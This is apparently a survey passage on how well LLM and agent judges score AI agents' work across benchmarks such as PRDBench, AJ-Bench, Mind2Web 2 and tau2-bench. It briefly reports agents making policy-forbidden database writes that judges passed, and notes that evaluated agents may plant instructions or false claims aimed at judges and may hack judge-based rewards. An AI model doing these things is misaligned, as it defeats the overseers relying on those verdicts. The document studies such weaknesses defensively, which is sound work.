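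Each PRDBench project starts from a product requirement document, which describes what the software should do. Each criterion comes with a command to run and the expected result. In one project, the software chooses a site for a logistics centre to serve McDonald's stores in Anhui province, China. For one criterion, the command runs a test that checks whether the site's coordinates fall within a range that covers the province. For another, the command runs a script, and the resulting map should show the stores in blue and the chosen site in red, with labelled axes and a legend.

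The second criterion needs a model that can read images, but the first needs no LLM. PRDBench has 408 such unit tests, and an ordinary script could read their results. The other criteria compare a program's printed output, or the files it creates, with the document's requirements, and an exact match would often be too strict.

To reduce the work of writing criteria, Fu and colleagues had coding agents draft each document, a sample implementation and the tests. Annotators then ran the tests and sent back corrections for at least five rounds per project. This took an average of eight hours per project, and the annotators did not need expert knowledge of its subject. The researchers removed the sample implementation before testing any coding agents.

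They also trained a judge, PRDJudge, from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. A much larger model produced 2,147 examples of judging, and the researchers kept the 1,742 whose scores matched human labels. They then discarded examples that were too long or misused tools, which left 911. The table shows how often each judge gave the same score as people on a three-level scale of fail, partial and pass.

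| Judge | Coding agents seen in training | New coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.83% | 95.83% |
| PRDJudge | 91.75% | 92.69% |
| Best general-purpose model | 90.64% | 88.10% |
| The 30-billion-parameter model before training | 70.52% | 55.46% |

The new coding agents may have worked on projects that were also in PRDJudge's training data. The training examples came from 88 submissions to a benchmark of only 50 projects, so PRDJudge had probably already seen many of the same criteria. The results show that it can judge unfamiliar code, but not that it would do as well on another benchmark.

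Running code also takes time. PRDJudge needed an average of 108 seconds per criterion, so checking all 1,258 one after another would take about 38 hours for each coding agent. The untrained model was even slower, partly because it had trouble stopping. It exchanged 347 messages to check that a project had a clear README file, many of them repeated attempts to finish, while PRDJudge exchanged nine.

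A judge can also run code and still misread the result. In one case, GPT-5.2 ran a program that imports data from a file, found that the output didn't exactly match the expected text, and gave the program a partial score. PRDJudge first read the requirement and the file template, then ran the program and passed it, as the human annotators had.

Fixed commands make this kind of judging manageable, but they require every coding agent to build the same interface. When Fu and colleagues removed that requirement, PRDJudge had to adapt each test to the coding agent's code, and differences between agents' scores shrank. The researchers could no longer tell whether the coding agent or the judge had caused a failed test, so they recommend keeping the interface fixed for now.

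Zhuge and colleagues had hoped that coding agents would use a judge's feedback to fix their own work. PRDBench tested this by giving each agent PRDJudge's report and a second attempt. Eight of the twelve agents improved and four got worse. Claude Code's pass rate rose from 56.65% to 70.25%, while that of a simpler agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.19% to 56.40%. Fu and colleagues suggest that such agents often break working parts of a project while fixing others. The improvements may be somewhat overstated, because the same judge wrote the feedback and graded the second attempt.

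Other work from 2026 suggests that agent judges come closest to people on visible results. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a judge agent matched 93.0% of human verdicts on whether software was usable, compared with 92.9% for people. In *WebCompass* (2026), which tested judges on code for web pages, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 to 0.96. The cheaper Sonnet 4.5 did consistently worse, and Haiku 4.5, the cheapest, did much worse. All three agreed with people more on edits and repairs than on new pages, where there are more acceptable solutions.

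Judges did less well on decisions that are hard to see in the finished product. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had agents judge the choices that other agents made when writing code to convert neuroscience data. Even when they had a human-written solution for comparison, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human evaluators. They caught most of the problems that the evaluators found, but also flagged many choices that the evaluators considered acceptable. The researchers therefore also tried counting a problem only when both judges flagged it.

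## AJ-Bench and judges that can query the environment

The DevAI judge could open the files a coding agent produced. Other agents leave their work in a database, a slide deck or a report that cites live web pages. In *AJ-Bench* (April 2026), Shi and colleagues tested whether judges do better when they can inspect these directly.

AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. In the search tasks, an agent must find facts and give sources for them, such as three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States in 2024. In the data tasks, it changes files or a Postgres database. In the office tasks, it edits slides, documents and spreadsheets.

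For the data and office tasks, a program repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and gives the judge access to the result. For search tasks, the judge gets a web browser. One office task is to move an image to the right side of a slide. The agent's log contains a few clicks at screen coordinates and one drag, but it doesn't show whether the mouse had grabbed the image. The agent judge clicked on the image in the replayed slide deck and read its position from the accessibility tree, a structured list of what is on the screen. The image had moved from 364 to 930 on the horizontal axis, well past the slide's centre at 834, so the judge passed the run.

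People checked most of the labels, but those in the smaller search set, called "Wide", come from a vote among six LLMs. On that set, a judge scores well by agreeing with other LLMs.

### Where tools helped

Shi and colleagues compared two models with and without tools. The table gives F1 scores, with successful work as the positive class. The "accepts everything" column, calculated from the published error rates, shows the score of a judge that passes every run.

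| Part of AJ-Bench | Runs | Accepts everything | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Wide | 27 | 64 | 60.84 | 65.93 | 63.65 | 72.47 |
| Search, Deep | 156 | 80 | 68.42 | 75.69 | 62.91 | 82.14 |
| Files | 129 | 62 | 60.41 | 67.54 | 60.31 | 72.60 |
| Postgres | 100 | 64 | 65.52 | 67.30 | 66.31 | 72.70 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 67 | 45.05 | 76.28 | 58.38 | 83.14 |
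| Word | 24 | 67 | 48.41 | 72.22 | 69.77 | 78.64 |
| Excel | 38 | 67 | 64.36 | 81.89 | 70.12 | 79.71 |
| Average | | 67 | 59.00 | 72.41 | 64.49 | 77.34 |

Tools raised the averages of both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek by about 13 points, but GPT-5-mini, which ran at low reasoning effort, gained 31.23 points on PowerPoint and only 1.78 on Postgres. The average weights all seven parts equally, so the office tasks make up three-sevenths of the average but a fifth of the runs. Weighting by the number of runs would cut GPT-5-mini's gain to about 9.5 points and raise DeepSeek's to nearly 14.

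Much of the unevenness probably comes from differences in how much the judge could already learn from the log. A judge can largely infer the effect of a database command from the command itself, but can learn almost nothing about a slide from a click at (174, 394). The office judges also received different instructions. The judge without tools was told to look for "any errors, inconsistencies, or failures in the execution", while the agent judge was told to focus on the end result and accept any method that achieved it. The first prompt seems likely to make a judge stricter, so the tools may not account for the whole office gain.

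The error rates support this suspicion.

| | Successful work rejected, without → with tools | Failed work accepted, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, PowerPoint | 67% → 29% | 14% → 16% |
| GPT-5-mini, Postgres | 26% → 29% | 46% → 35% |
| DeepSeek, Postgres | 11% → 6% | 70% → 57% |
| DeepSeek, Files | 30% → 9% | 50% → 49% |
| DeepSeek, Search, Deep | 49% → 17% | 21% → 36% |

On PowerPoint, GPT-5-mini improved entirely by accepting good work it had previously rejected. On Postgres, it got better at catching failures, which raises F1 for successful work less. Its agreement with the labels rose from 63% to 68% on Postgres and from 60% to 78% on PowerPoint, so the two gains differ less in agreement than in F1.

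DeepSeek's results are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a judge for training rewards. Even with tools, it passed more than half of the failed database runs and about half of the failed file runs. On the larger search set, it accepted false items more often with tools than without, yet its F1 score rose by 19 points because it also rejected far fewer true ones.

DeepSeek made most of its remaining errors after gathering the evidence. On Postgres, about 91% came from misreading tool output or reasoning badly from correct evidence. In one file task, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The judge compared the files, found seven duplicate pairs, and saw that one copy of each was still in its original place. It called the agent's reading of the task "defensible" and passed the run, but the benchmark's script fails any run that leaves a copy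 behind. Many people would also have kept one copy, so this error is partly a dispute about what the instruction meant, which no tool could settle.

Better access to the final state can still help. *OpenComputer* (2026) used 120 computer tasks to compare an LLM judge, which chose screenshots to examine and could request more, with code that read the application's exact state. The judge matched people's verdicts on 95 tasks, and the code matched them on 113. Some failed runs looked almost right on screen, and a terminal window often showed only part of what had happened. A judge with tools for reading files and settings directly might have caught more of these failures.

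### Whether agents beat the best tool-free judges

Shi and colleagues write that their agent judge "consistently outperforms" the best LLM judges, but their own results contradict this. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.05 without tools, ahead of the GPT-5-mini agent's 72.41. The DeepSeek agent did beat Gemini, by 2.3 points, but only because of the office tasks and a narrow lead on the larger search set. Gemini scored higher on the other three parts:

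| | Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|
| Search, Wide | 72.70 | 72.47 |
| Search, Deep | 81.26 | 82.14 |
| Files | 75.69 | 72.60 |
| Postgres | 73.20 | 72.70 |
| PowerPoint | 76.10 | 83.14 |
| Word | 72.14 | 78.64 |
| Excel | 74.28 | 79.71 |

Most of the tool-free judges are weak baselines. Nine of the thirteen averaged lower than a judge that accepts everything would. On the larger search set, six of them scored between 81 and 82, barely above the 80 for accepting everything. A score in the sixties therefore means little on this benchmark, though accepting everything still isn't a good policy, since it catches no failures.

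The claim that tools help a given model holds up better, though it has exceptions. AJ-Bench gave tools to four more models on three parts of the benchmark, and 11 of the 12 scores improved, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks fell from 69.76 to 62.72. Results also depend on the software that runs the judge. When the agent judge used ReAct, a common design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5-mini scored 51.13 on the smaller search set, well below its 60.84 without tools, but DeepSeek's score on PowerPoint rose to 95.24.

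With so few runs in some parts, differences like these can easily be luck. For GPT-5-mini, the 95% confidence intervals with and without tools overlap on Postgres but are far apart on PowerPoint. The intervals reflect only how much the scores varied across three repeats of the same test, so they don't account for the chance that another 42 PowerPoint runs would have given a different result.

### More reasoning, more turns, more input

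Extra reasoning did not reliably improve the agent judges. GPT-5-mini averaged 72.41 at low effort, 75.99 at medium and 73.83 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.34 without its thinking mode and 77.11 with it, a gap much smaller than the variation between repeated tests. DeepSeek's errors on the larger search set are consistent with this. With thinking mode on, the share caused by misread tool outputs fell from 40% to 30%, but the share caused by faulty reasoning about correct evidence rose from 54% to 68%.

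Allowing the judge more turns, and so more chances to use a tool and read the result, raised F1 in every part of the benchmark the researchers tested. The gains were largest when the turn limit was low. Word and PowerPoint tasks benefited most, perhaps because the judge had to find the right page or slide before it could check anything.

For the office tasks, the researchers also varied how the judge saw the screen. Screenshots alone worked best on Word, while combining them with the accessibility tree worked best on Excel. On PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as both together. Extra input costs more and can distract the judge, so a developer would do better to test each kind of input on a sample of the real work than to supply everything available.

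### Five agent judges on fixed pairs of answers

The revised survey by You and colleagues is less favourable to agent judges. It compares five agent judges with three tool-free reward models on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, which use pairs of responses to test chat, safety and reasoning.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent judges* | | | |
| TIR-Judge | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
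| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| *Reasoning without tools* | | | |
| RRM | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

The five agent judges have little in common. TIR-Judge was trained with reinforcement learning to run code while judging. Agentic Reward Model adds checks for factual accuracy and instruction-following to an ordinary preference score. Multi-Agent Verification uses separate verifiers to approve or reject different aspects of an answer, then adds up the approvals. These verifiers need not use outside evidence. VerifiAgent chooses among tools such as a search engine and a Python interpreter, and Themis calls external services.

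TIR-Judge was the only agent judge to beat all three tool-free models on RM-Bench, but tools may not be the main reason. Its lead over the best of them was almost as large on chat (80.1 to 69.3) as on code (69.0 to 56.7), although running a program is much less useful for judging a conversation. Better training or a better base model would explain a lead in both areas. The weaker results of Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent are also hard to attribute to tool use, because both ran on Qwen3-8B, a general model, while the tool-free judges had been trained specifically for this kind of comparison.

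These benchmarks also give a judge little reason to gather evidence, because there is no file or database to check the responses against. A search can settle a disputed fact, and running code can settle some coding questions. But tools don't help when two chat replies differ in tone or helpfulness, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Pass/fail checks can also give both responses the same verdict, even though the benchmark requires the judge to choose one.

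AJ-Bench has nearly the opposite bias, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks where looking beyond the log would help the judge. Neither kind of benchmark can show whether agent judges are better in general. A developer needs to know how often the text lacks the evidence that decides a case, which depends on the work being judged.

### A tree of checks

In most of AJ-Bench, the judge has to decide what to inspect. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the source of AJ-Bench's larger search set, takes a more structured approach. It tests AI search systems on 130 tasks that take people 18 minutes on average and require them to open about 110 web pages. Many of the answers, such as prices, change over time, so a fixed answer key would soon be out of date. But each task's requirements stay the same, and its own judge script breaks them into a tree of small checks.

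One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. For each piece, the script uses an LLM to extract the name, price and link from the answer. In a second call, the LLM receives the text and a screenshot of the linked page and judges whether the page supports the claim. Each of these checks is a leaf of the tree and gets a score of 0 or 1.

The scores then move up the tree. Some checks are "critical", which means that failing one fails the whole branch. If a branch $v$ has critical checks $K(v)$ and other checks $N(v)$, its score is

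$$s(v) = \Big(\prod_{c \in K(v)} \mathbb{1}[s(c) = 1]\Big) \times \operatorname{mean}\{s(w) : w \in N(v)\}.$$

The product is 1 if every critical check passes and 0 if any fails. In a branch with only critical checks, the mean counts as 1.

The furniture budget is critical, so an answer that exceeds it scores 0, however good the furniture is. The five pieces are not critical, so an answer with three suitable pieces within the budget scores 0.6. Every requirement for an individual piece is critical, because a wardrobe of the wrong size is no use to the buyer even if its price is right.

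The script can also save money by stopping early. If a task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, and the answer gives the wrong paper, the judge doesn't check the email. The savings matter because the trees average 50 nodes and the largest has 603.

To test the judges, an evaluator who knew the tasks but had not built any judges repeated 720 of the checks by hand and disagreed with the judges on 35. A developer of the judges then reviewed those cases with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error and one to sources that contradicted each other. The remaining seven were mistakes by the judges, which gives them an accuracy of 99.03%. In four of the seven, the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page that the judge's copy didn't show.

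The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the developer reviewed only disagreements and would not have noticed an error that the judge and the evaluator both missed. Agreement before the review was 95.1%. Even if each check were 99% accurate and errors were independent, the judge would get every leaf right in a task of average size (34 leaves) only about 72% of the time.

Still, this is far better than DeepSeek's result on AJ-Bench's version of these tasks, where it accepted 36% of the false items. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different answers and models. A likely reason for the gap is that in *Mind2Web 2* people had already decided what to check and what counted as a pass, so the LLM only had to answer small questions about one page at a time.

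Writing the tasks and judges took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the scripts and fixed many of its own errors, and people then corrected the scripts in two rounds. The second round used real answers from six search systems, which often revealed valid answers that a script had not allowed for. This effort makes sense for a benchmark used to test many systems on the same tasks, but for a question that a user asks only once, having a person check the answer would take far less work.

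### What agent judges cost to run

You et al. list computation and delay among the main drawbacks of agent judges. Each action needs another call to the model, and the judge often can't choose its next action until it has read the last result, so adding more computers doesn't remove the delay. This can make agent judges too slow for live moderation or for providing rewards during training. In the first version of their survey, they add that training a judge to plan and use tools is also expensive, because imitating good examples is often not enough and reinforcement learning requires many long runs.

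Shi and colleagues, citing their budget, ran only two models as agent judges on the full benchmark, and neither was Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5. Token use varies with a judge's design, even among judges that evaluate the same kind of work. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a simple judge used 3,400 to 3,700 tokens per run with four models and 14,300 with Gemini, which counts images differently. Two more elaborate methods used several times as many tokens.

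Replaying a run also requires an environment that someone can reset. Shi and colleagues gave each office run its own cloud machine and dropped tasks whose final state changed when they repeated the actions. Many real tasks would fail that test. Repeating a refund agent's actions could pay the customer twice, so its judge would need a copy of the payment records or read-only access to them. Read-only access is sensible in any case, because an office judge that can type and drag could damage the document it is supposed to check.

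Web pages change, so a judge that opens a shop's page a week after the agent did may find a new price and mark a correct answer wrong. To avoid this, Gou and colleagues saved a copy of every page an answer cited before judging the answer. Some sites blocked their software, so people had to open those pages by hand. Shi and colleagues left out topics such as shopping and travel, where prices and links change quickly. This made their test easier to repeat but less like the searches people do.

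The judges in *Mind2Web 2* check whether a cited page supports a claim, but not whether the page itself is reliable. An answer that accurately repeats a false statement from a website can therefore pass.

A judge that reads pages, files and logs may be misled by text in them. Some of it may come from strangers, and some from the agent under evaluation, which has an incentive to get a good verdict. The text might make false claims about the work or contain instructions aimed at the judge. An LLM judge of finished answers faces the same problem, but an agent judge reads more material and can act on it. When several judges share their findings, one misled judge can mislead the others. You et al. recommend limiting the judge's permissions, setting clear rules for when it must stop, and referring cases to a person when the judge can't settle them safely.

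The danger is greater if the verdict is also used as a training reward, because the model being trained may learn to hack the reward. Gou and colleagues keep the judging scripts for 120 of their 130 tasks private, partly to prevent developers from using them as reward models.

Judges that can open real records raise privacy concerns. To check whether an agent updated a patient's appointment, the judge may have to read the patient's file, and its notes may then contain medical details. Some agent judges keep such notes for later cases, which could expose one person's information while the judge is evaluating work for another. You et al. suggest deciding in advance what a judge may store, for how long, and who can see it. A simpler precaution for many tasks is to have the judge keep only the verdict and a pointer to the evidence, and delete everything else when the case is closed.

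## tau2-bench and a fixed rule that caught what judges missed

Code can check some final states without a judge, for example by comparing two copies of a database, which takes almost no compute. τ²-bench, one of the sources of AgentProcessBench's tasks, scores customer-service agents this way, so researchers can use it to compare LLM judges with code on the same runs.

### Customers, policies and a database

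Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, developed the original τ-bench. In a typical airline task, a simulated customer wants to fly to a different airport. The agent has to ask for the details, check the airline's policy, find new flights and rebook the customer if the policy allows. The retail tasks involve order changes, returns and exchanges. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also uses tools.

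The benchmark's code compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state a correct run would have produced. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) notes that the agent must also give the customer any information the task requires. In many tasks the agent should refuse, so the database should not change.

A company with real customers has no such answer key, and it may have an LLM judge read the transcripts instead. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether the judge is a good substitute. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, each attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. They tried every task three times under each of four safeguard settings, which gave 2,160 runs. Im scored every run in four ways.

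| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | The final database and the correct one |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | The transcript, including tool calls |
| LLM judge with policy | The same transcript and the policy document |
| Write rule | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one happened |

The write rule passes a run if its two yes-or-no answers match. It therefore fails a run that missed a required write or made a forbidden one. The rule doesn't need a model.

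In one run, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark and the write rule both fail the run, but the LLM judge passes it.

### Consistent but wrong

Im ran the judge twice on every run, and the two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. But the judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 runs that the benchmark passed.

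These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all runs, which explains both percentages. A judge that passed every run would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, less than three points below the real judge. Two judges that each passed a random 95% of runs would agree with each other about 90% of the time.

A judge with high self-agreement has little random noise in its verdicts, but they can still be wrong. A majority vote over repeated calls will therefore hardly help. The judge's stated confidence may not help either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a judge of phone agents reported high confidence in at least 95% of its verdicts, whichever model it ran on.

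To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the scores. They decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. On the first question, the benchmark matched their labels on an estimated 81.8% of runs, the write rule on 76.6% and the judge on 58.4%. Passing every run would have matched 56.8%.

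On policy compliance, none of the four methods beat the 68.8% scored by passing every run. The annotators also found this question hard. They agreed on 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after they met to clarify the criteria and labelled the runs again.

### Eleven forbidden writes

Eleven of the 120 labelled runs contained a forbidden write that the annotators confirmed was wrong. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. It had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, a wrong write decision is any run where the annotators disagreed with what the agent changed or left unchanged, including the 11 forbidden writes. A good run is one the annotators approved on all three questions.

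| Method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Good runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

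The write rule's perfect score in the first column was guaranteed, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if it contained a write that the answer key didn't call for, which is what the rule checks. The judges' results in that column are more informative but imprecise. With only 11 cases, Sol's 6 misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 23% to 83%.

The rule also caught fewer wrong decisions than Sol did without the policy. In 25 of the 29 cases that the rule missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but the write's content or timing was wrong. For example, an agent that moves a customer to the wrong flight would pass the rule. Sol also rejected more good runs than the rule did, and the study's results do not establish which was more accurate overall.

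The policy document hardly changed the weaker judges' verdicts. With it, Sol caught every forbidden write but also rejected most good runs. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' tool calls, also found that extra information doesn't always help. Giving judges the correct answer sometimes made their verdicts worse, while structured rubrics improved them by up to 6.5 points.

### What the rule has to be told

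The comparison is unequal because a judge must work out from the conversation whether the policy allows a cancellation, while the rule looks up an answer that someone has already worked out.

Im suggests that a company could record whether each type of request should change the database. That would work for questions about baggage allowances, which should never change it. But an airline may allow or forbid a cancellation depending on the fare class and the timing, so a single entry for "cancel" would be wrong for some customers. The company would have to write code to check these conditions, which is practical for a fare class in the booking record but much harder for a condition that depends on what the customer said.

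The value of such a rule also depends on how often agents make forbidden writes. The rule flagged such writes in 60 of the 540 runs without safeguards: 58 of the 300 airline runs and only two of the 240 retail runs, where few tasks require a refusal.

None of Im's judges could query the database, so the study provides no direct evidence about agent judges. Shi and colleagues found that agent judges were usually more accurate when they had such access. One of Im's other experiments also suggests that a query could help. In three of the four safeguard settings, GPT-4.1-mini checked each write before the agent made it, using the policy and a digest of recent messages that kept only the first 800 characters of each.

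In one retail run, the customer's order was still pending, so the agent was allowed to change it. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, past the point where the digest cut it off. The checker rejected the change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status, and the run ended without the change. A single query would have confirmed the status. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden writes in any combination of agent and domain, but Im did not measure how much the shortened digest contributed to this.

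### A simple judge for phone agents

A more elaborate judge of transcripts may not solve the problem either. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compares six judging methods on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones, with human labels for success or failure. Five come from earlier benchmarks. The sixth, which the researchers designed as a simple baseline, gives a model the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, and asks whether the agent succeeded. The table shows each method's accuracy with five models.

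| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | **90.9%** | **90.8%** | **85.7%** | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| SPA-Bench: all screenshots, detailed guidelines | 89.8% | 90.6% | 80.1% | 82.2% | 84.7% |
| AgentRewardBench: last screenshot, summary of steps | 89.3% | 82.8% | 84.9% | **86.1%** | **87.2%** |
| AndroidArena: mostly text | 87.7% | 88.2% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
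| A3: last screenshot and screen elements | 83.8% | 76.4% | 81.5% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| A3: list of sub-goals, each checked separately | 83.7% | 78.1% | 80.0% | 81.9% | 81.3% |

The simple baseline was the most accurate method with three of the five models. Its lead over the runner-up was within the margin of error each time, so the results don't show that it is the best method. In these results, the other methods' extra complexity did little to improve accuracy. With GPT-5-mini, the SPA-Bench method used about six times as many tokens as the baseline and was no more accurate.

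The choice of model affected the kind of error as well as the number. With GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five older methods got the same 48 runs wrong. Of these, 30 were successful runs that the judges rejected, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen, 71 of 78 such runs were failed runs that the judges accepted.

Some of these failures would be easy for code to catch. In one task, the agent had to create a note with a given file name and text. Judges saw both on the screen and passed the run, but the agent never saved the note, so the file didn't exist.

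AndroidWorld, one of the benchmarks that supplied the runs, has code that inspects the phone's state in this way. The researchers compared the code with three judges that used the simple baseline method, then used each as the reward for training an agent. The last column gives the agent's best success rate on AndroidWorld's easy tasks.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Success after training |
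|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's code | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

The code rarely passed bad runs, but it failed about one good run in eight, twice as many as GPT-5-mini or Qwen did. The training result overstates the code's advantage, because the same code measured success afterwards. An agent that learned to satisfy the code would score well even on runs where people disagreed with the code's verdict.

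### When the code is wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning, actions and screenshots from 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, looking for good work that code had rejected.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
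| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). A WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the benchmark's answer check rejected the list. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a bot-blocking test.

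These figures apply only to failures. If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks on a benchmark, and a tenth of the 60 failures should have passed, its true success rate is 46%. Such errors can also change the ranking of two agents if one more often finds valid solutions that the code marks as failures.

The errors depended on what the code checked. WorkArena's code checks particular fields in business records, and the audit found no mistakes in its 24 verdicts, though with so few verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. WebArena's errors came from matching answers too strictly. OSWorld's code missed valid solutions that its designers had not expected.

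Two LLM judges read every run in the audit, and people reviewed all 74 cases where the judges disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 where they agreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the judge or group of reviewers, so the overall 15.3% is a rough estimate. Without screenshots, one judge found 8 cases of rejected good work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

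A faulty answer key can cause errors in both directions. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task from the original τ-bench in which a customer's flight is delayed. The policy allows compensation only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and the customer wants neither. But the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate. A database comparison would fail an agent that correctly refused and could pass one that broke the policy. Im's write rule would produce the same errors, because it takes the expected write from the same kind of key.

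Such errors were common in the original airline tasks. Princeton's leaderboard for AI agents removed tasks with known problems and keeps only 26 of the 50, according to its *Benchmark* page for τ-bench. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that included cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling. Sierra has since fixed many tasks. Faulty keys may also explain some of τ²-bench's nine rejections of good runs in Im's study, since the annotators never saw the keys.

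LLM judges can help find these mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcript, policy and answer key for failed τ-bench runs and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The judges had instructions to first rule out runs in which the agent clearly broke the policy, then assess whether it reasonably followed the customer's requests. Like Dong and colleagues' audit, this method covers only runs that the code marked as failed, so it would miss an agent that issued the forbidden certificate and passed.

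## RACER and the choice between a cheap and an expensive judge

When no simple rule can check the work, a developer has to decide how much to spend on an LLM judge. Letting the judge reason at length before it answers costs more. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this reasoning by comparing two modes of each Qwen3 model it tests, one with a long reasoning trace and one without. The cheaper mode still writes a short explanation before its verdict.

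### The same model in two modes

The models judged pairs of responses from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The token ratios in the table come from a run that used long reasoning on more than 99% of cases.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, short explanation | Accuracy, long reasoning | Gain | Tokens, relative to short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 points | 19.1 times |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 points | 6.3 times |
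| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 points | 6.4 times |

Long reasoning gave the largest gains for its cost in maths and coding. In safety and knowledge, the gains were small and sometimes negative.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a similar comparison on RewardBench and also tried giving the judge a rubric instead of letting it reason. These are their results for the 4B model:

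| RewardBench category | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning | Computation for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 1.5 times |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% | 1.5 times |
| Maths and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% | 2.5 times |

On safety, the rubric raised accuracy by 11 points, while reasoning raised it by less than four and needed more computation. This is probably because safety verdicts depend on a policy, such as which requests a model should refuse, and a judge can't work out a policy it hasn't been given. Reasoning also did little for a judge that was too weak. The 0.6B model scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety with or without reasoning, which is worse than guessing.

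The ratios in the two studies differ because Jayarao and colleagues counted all computation, including reading the question and both answers, which is the same in both modes, while Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens that the judge generated. API providers usually charge more for generated tokens than for input, so the ratio between a developer's bills for the two modes would tend to fall between the two studies' ratios.

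Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found three patterns. The first is that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something. One JudgeBench question depends on a count of factors of 7, which is eight because 49 contributes two. The short-explanation judge chose the more detailed answer, whose count was too low, while the reasoning judge worked out the count and chose the other answer.

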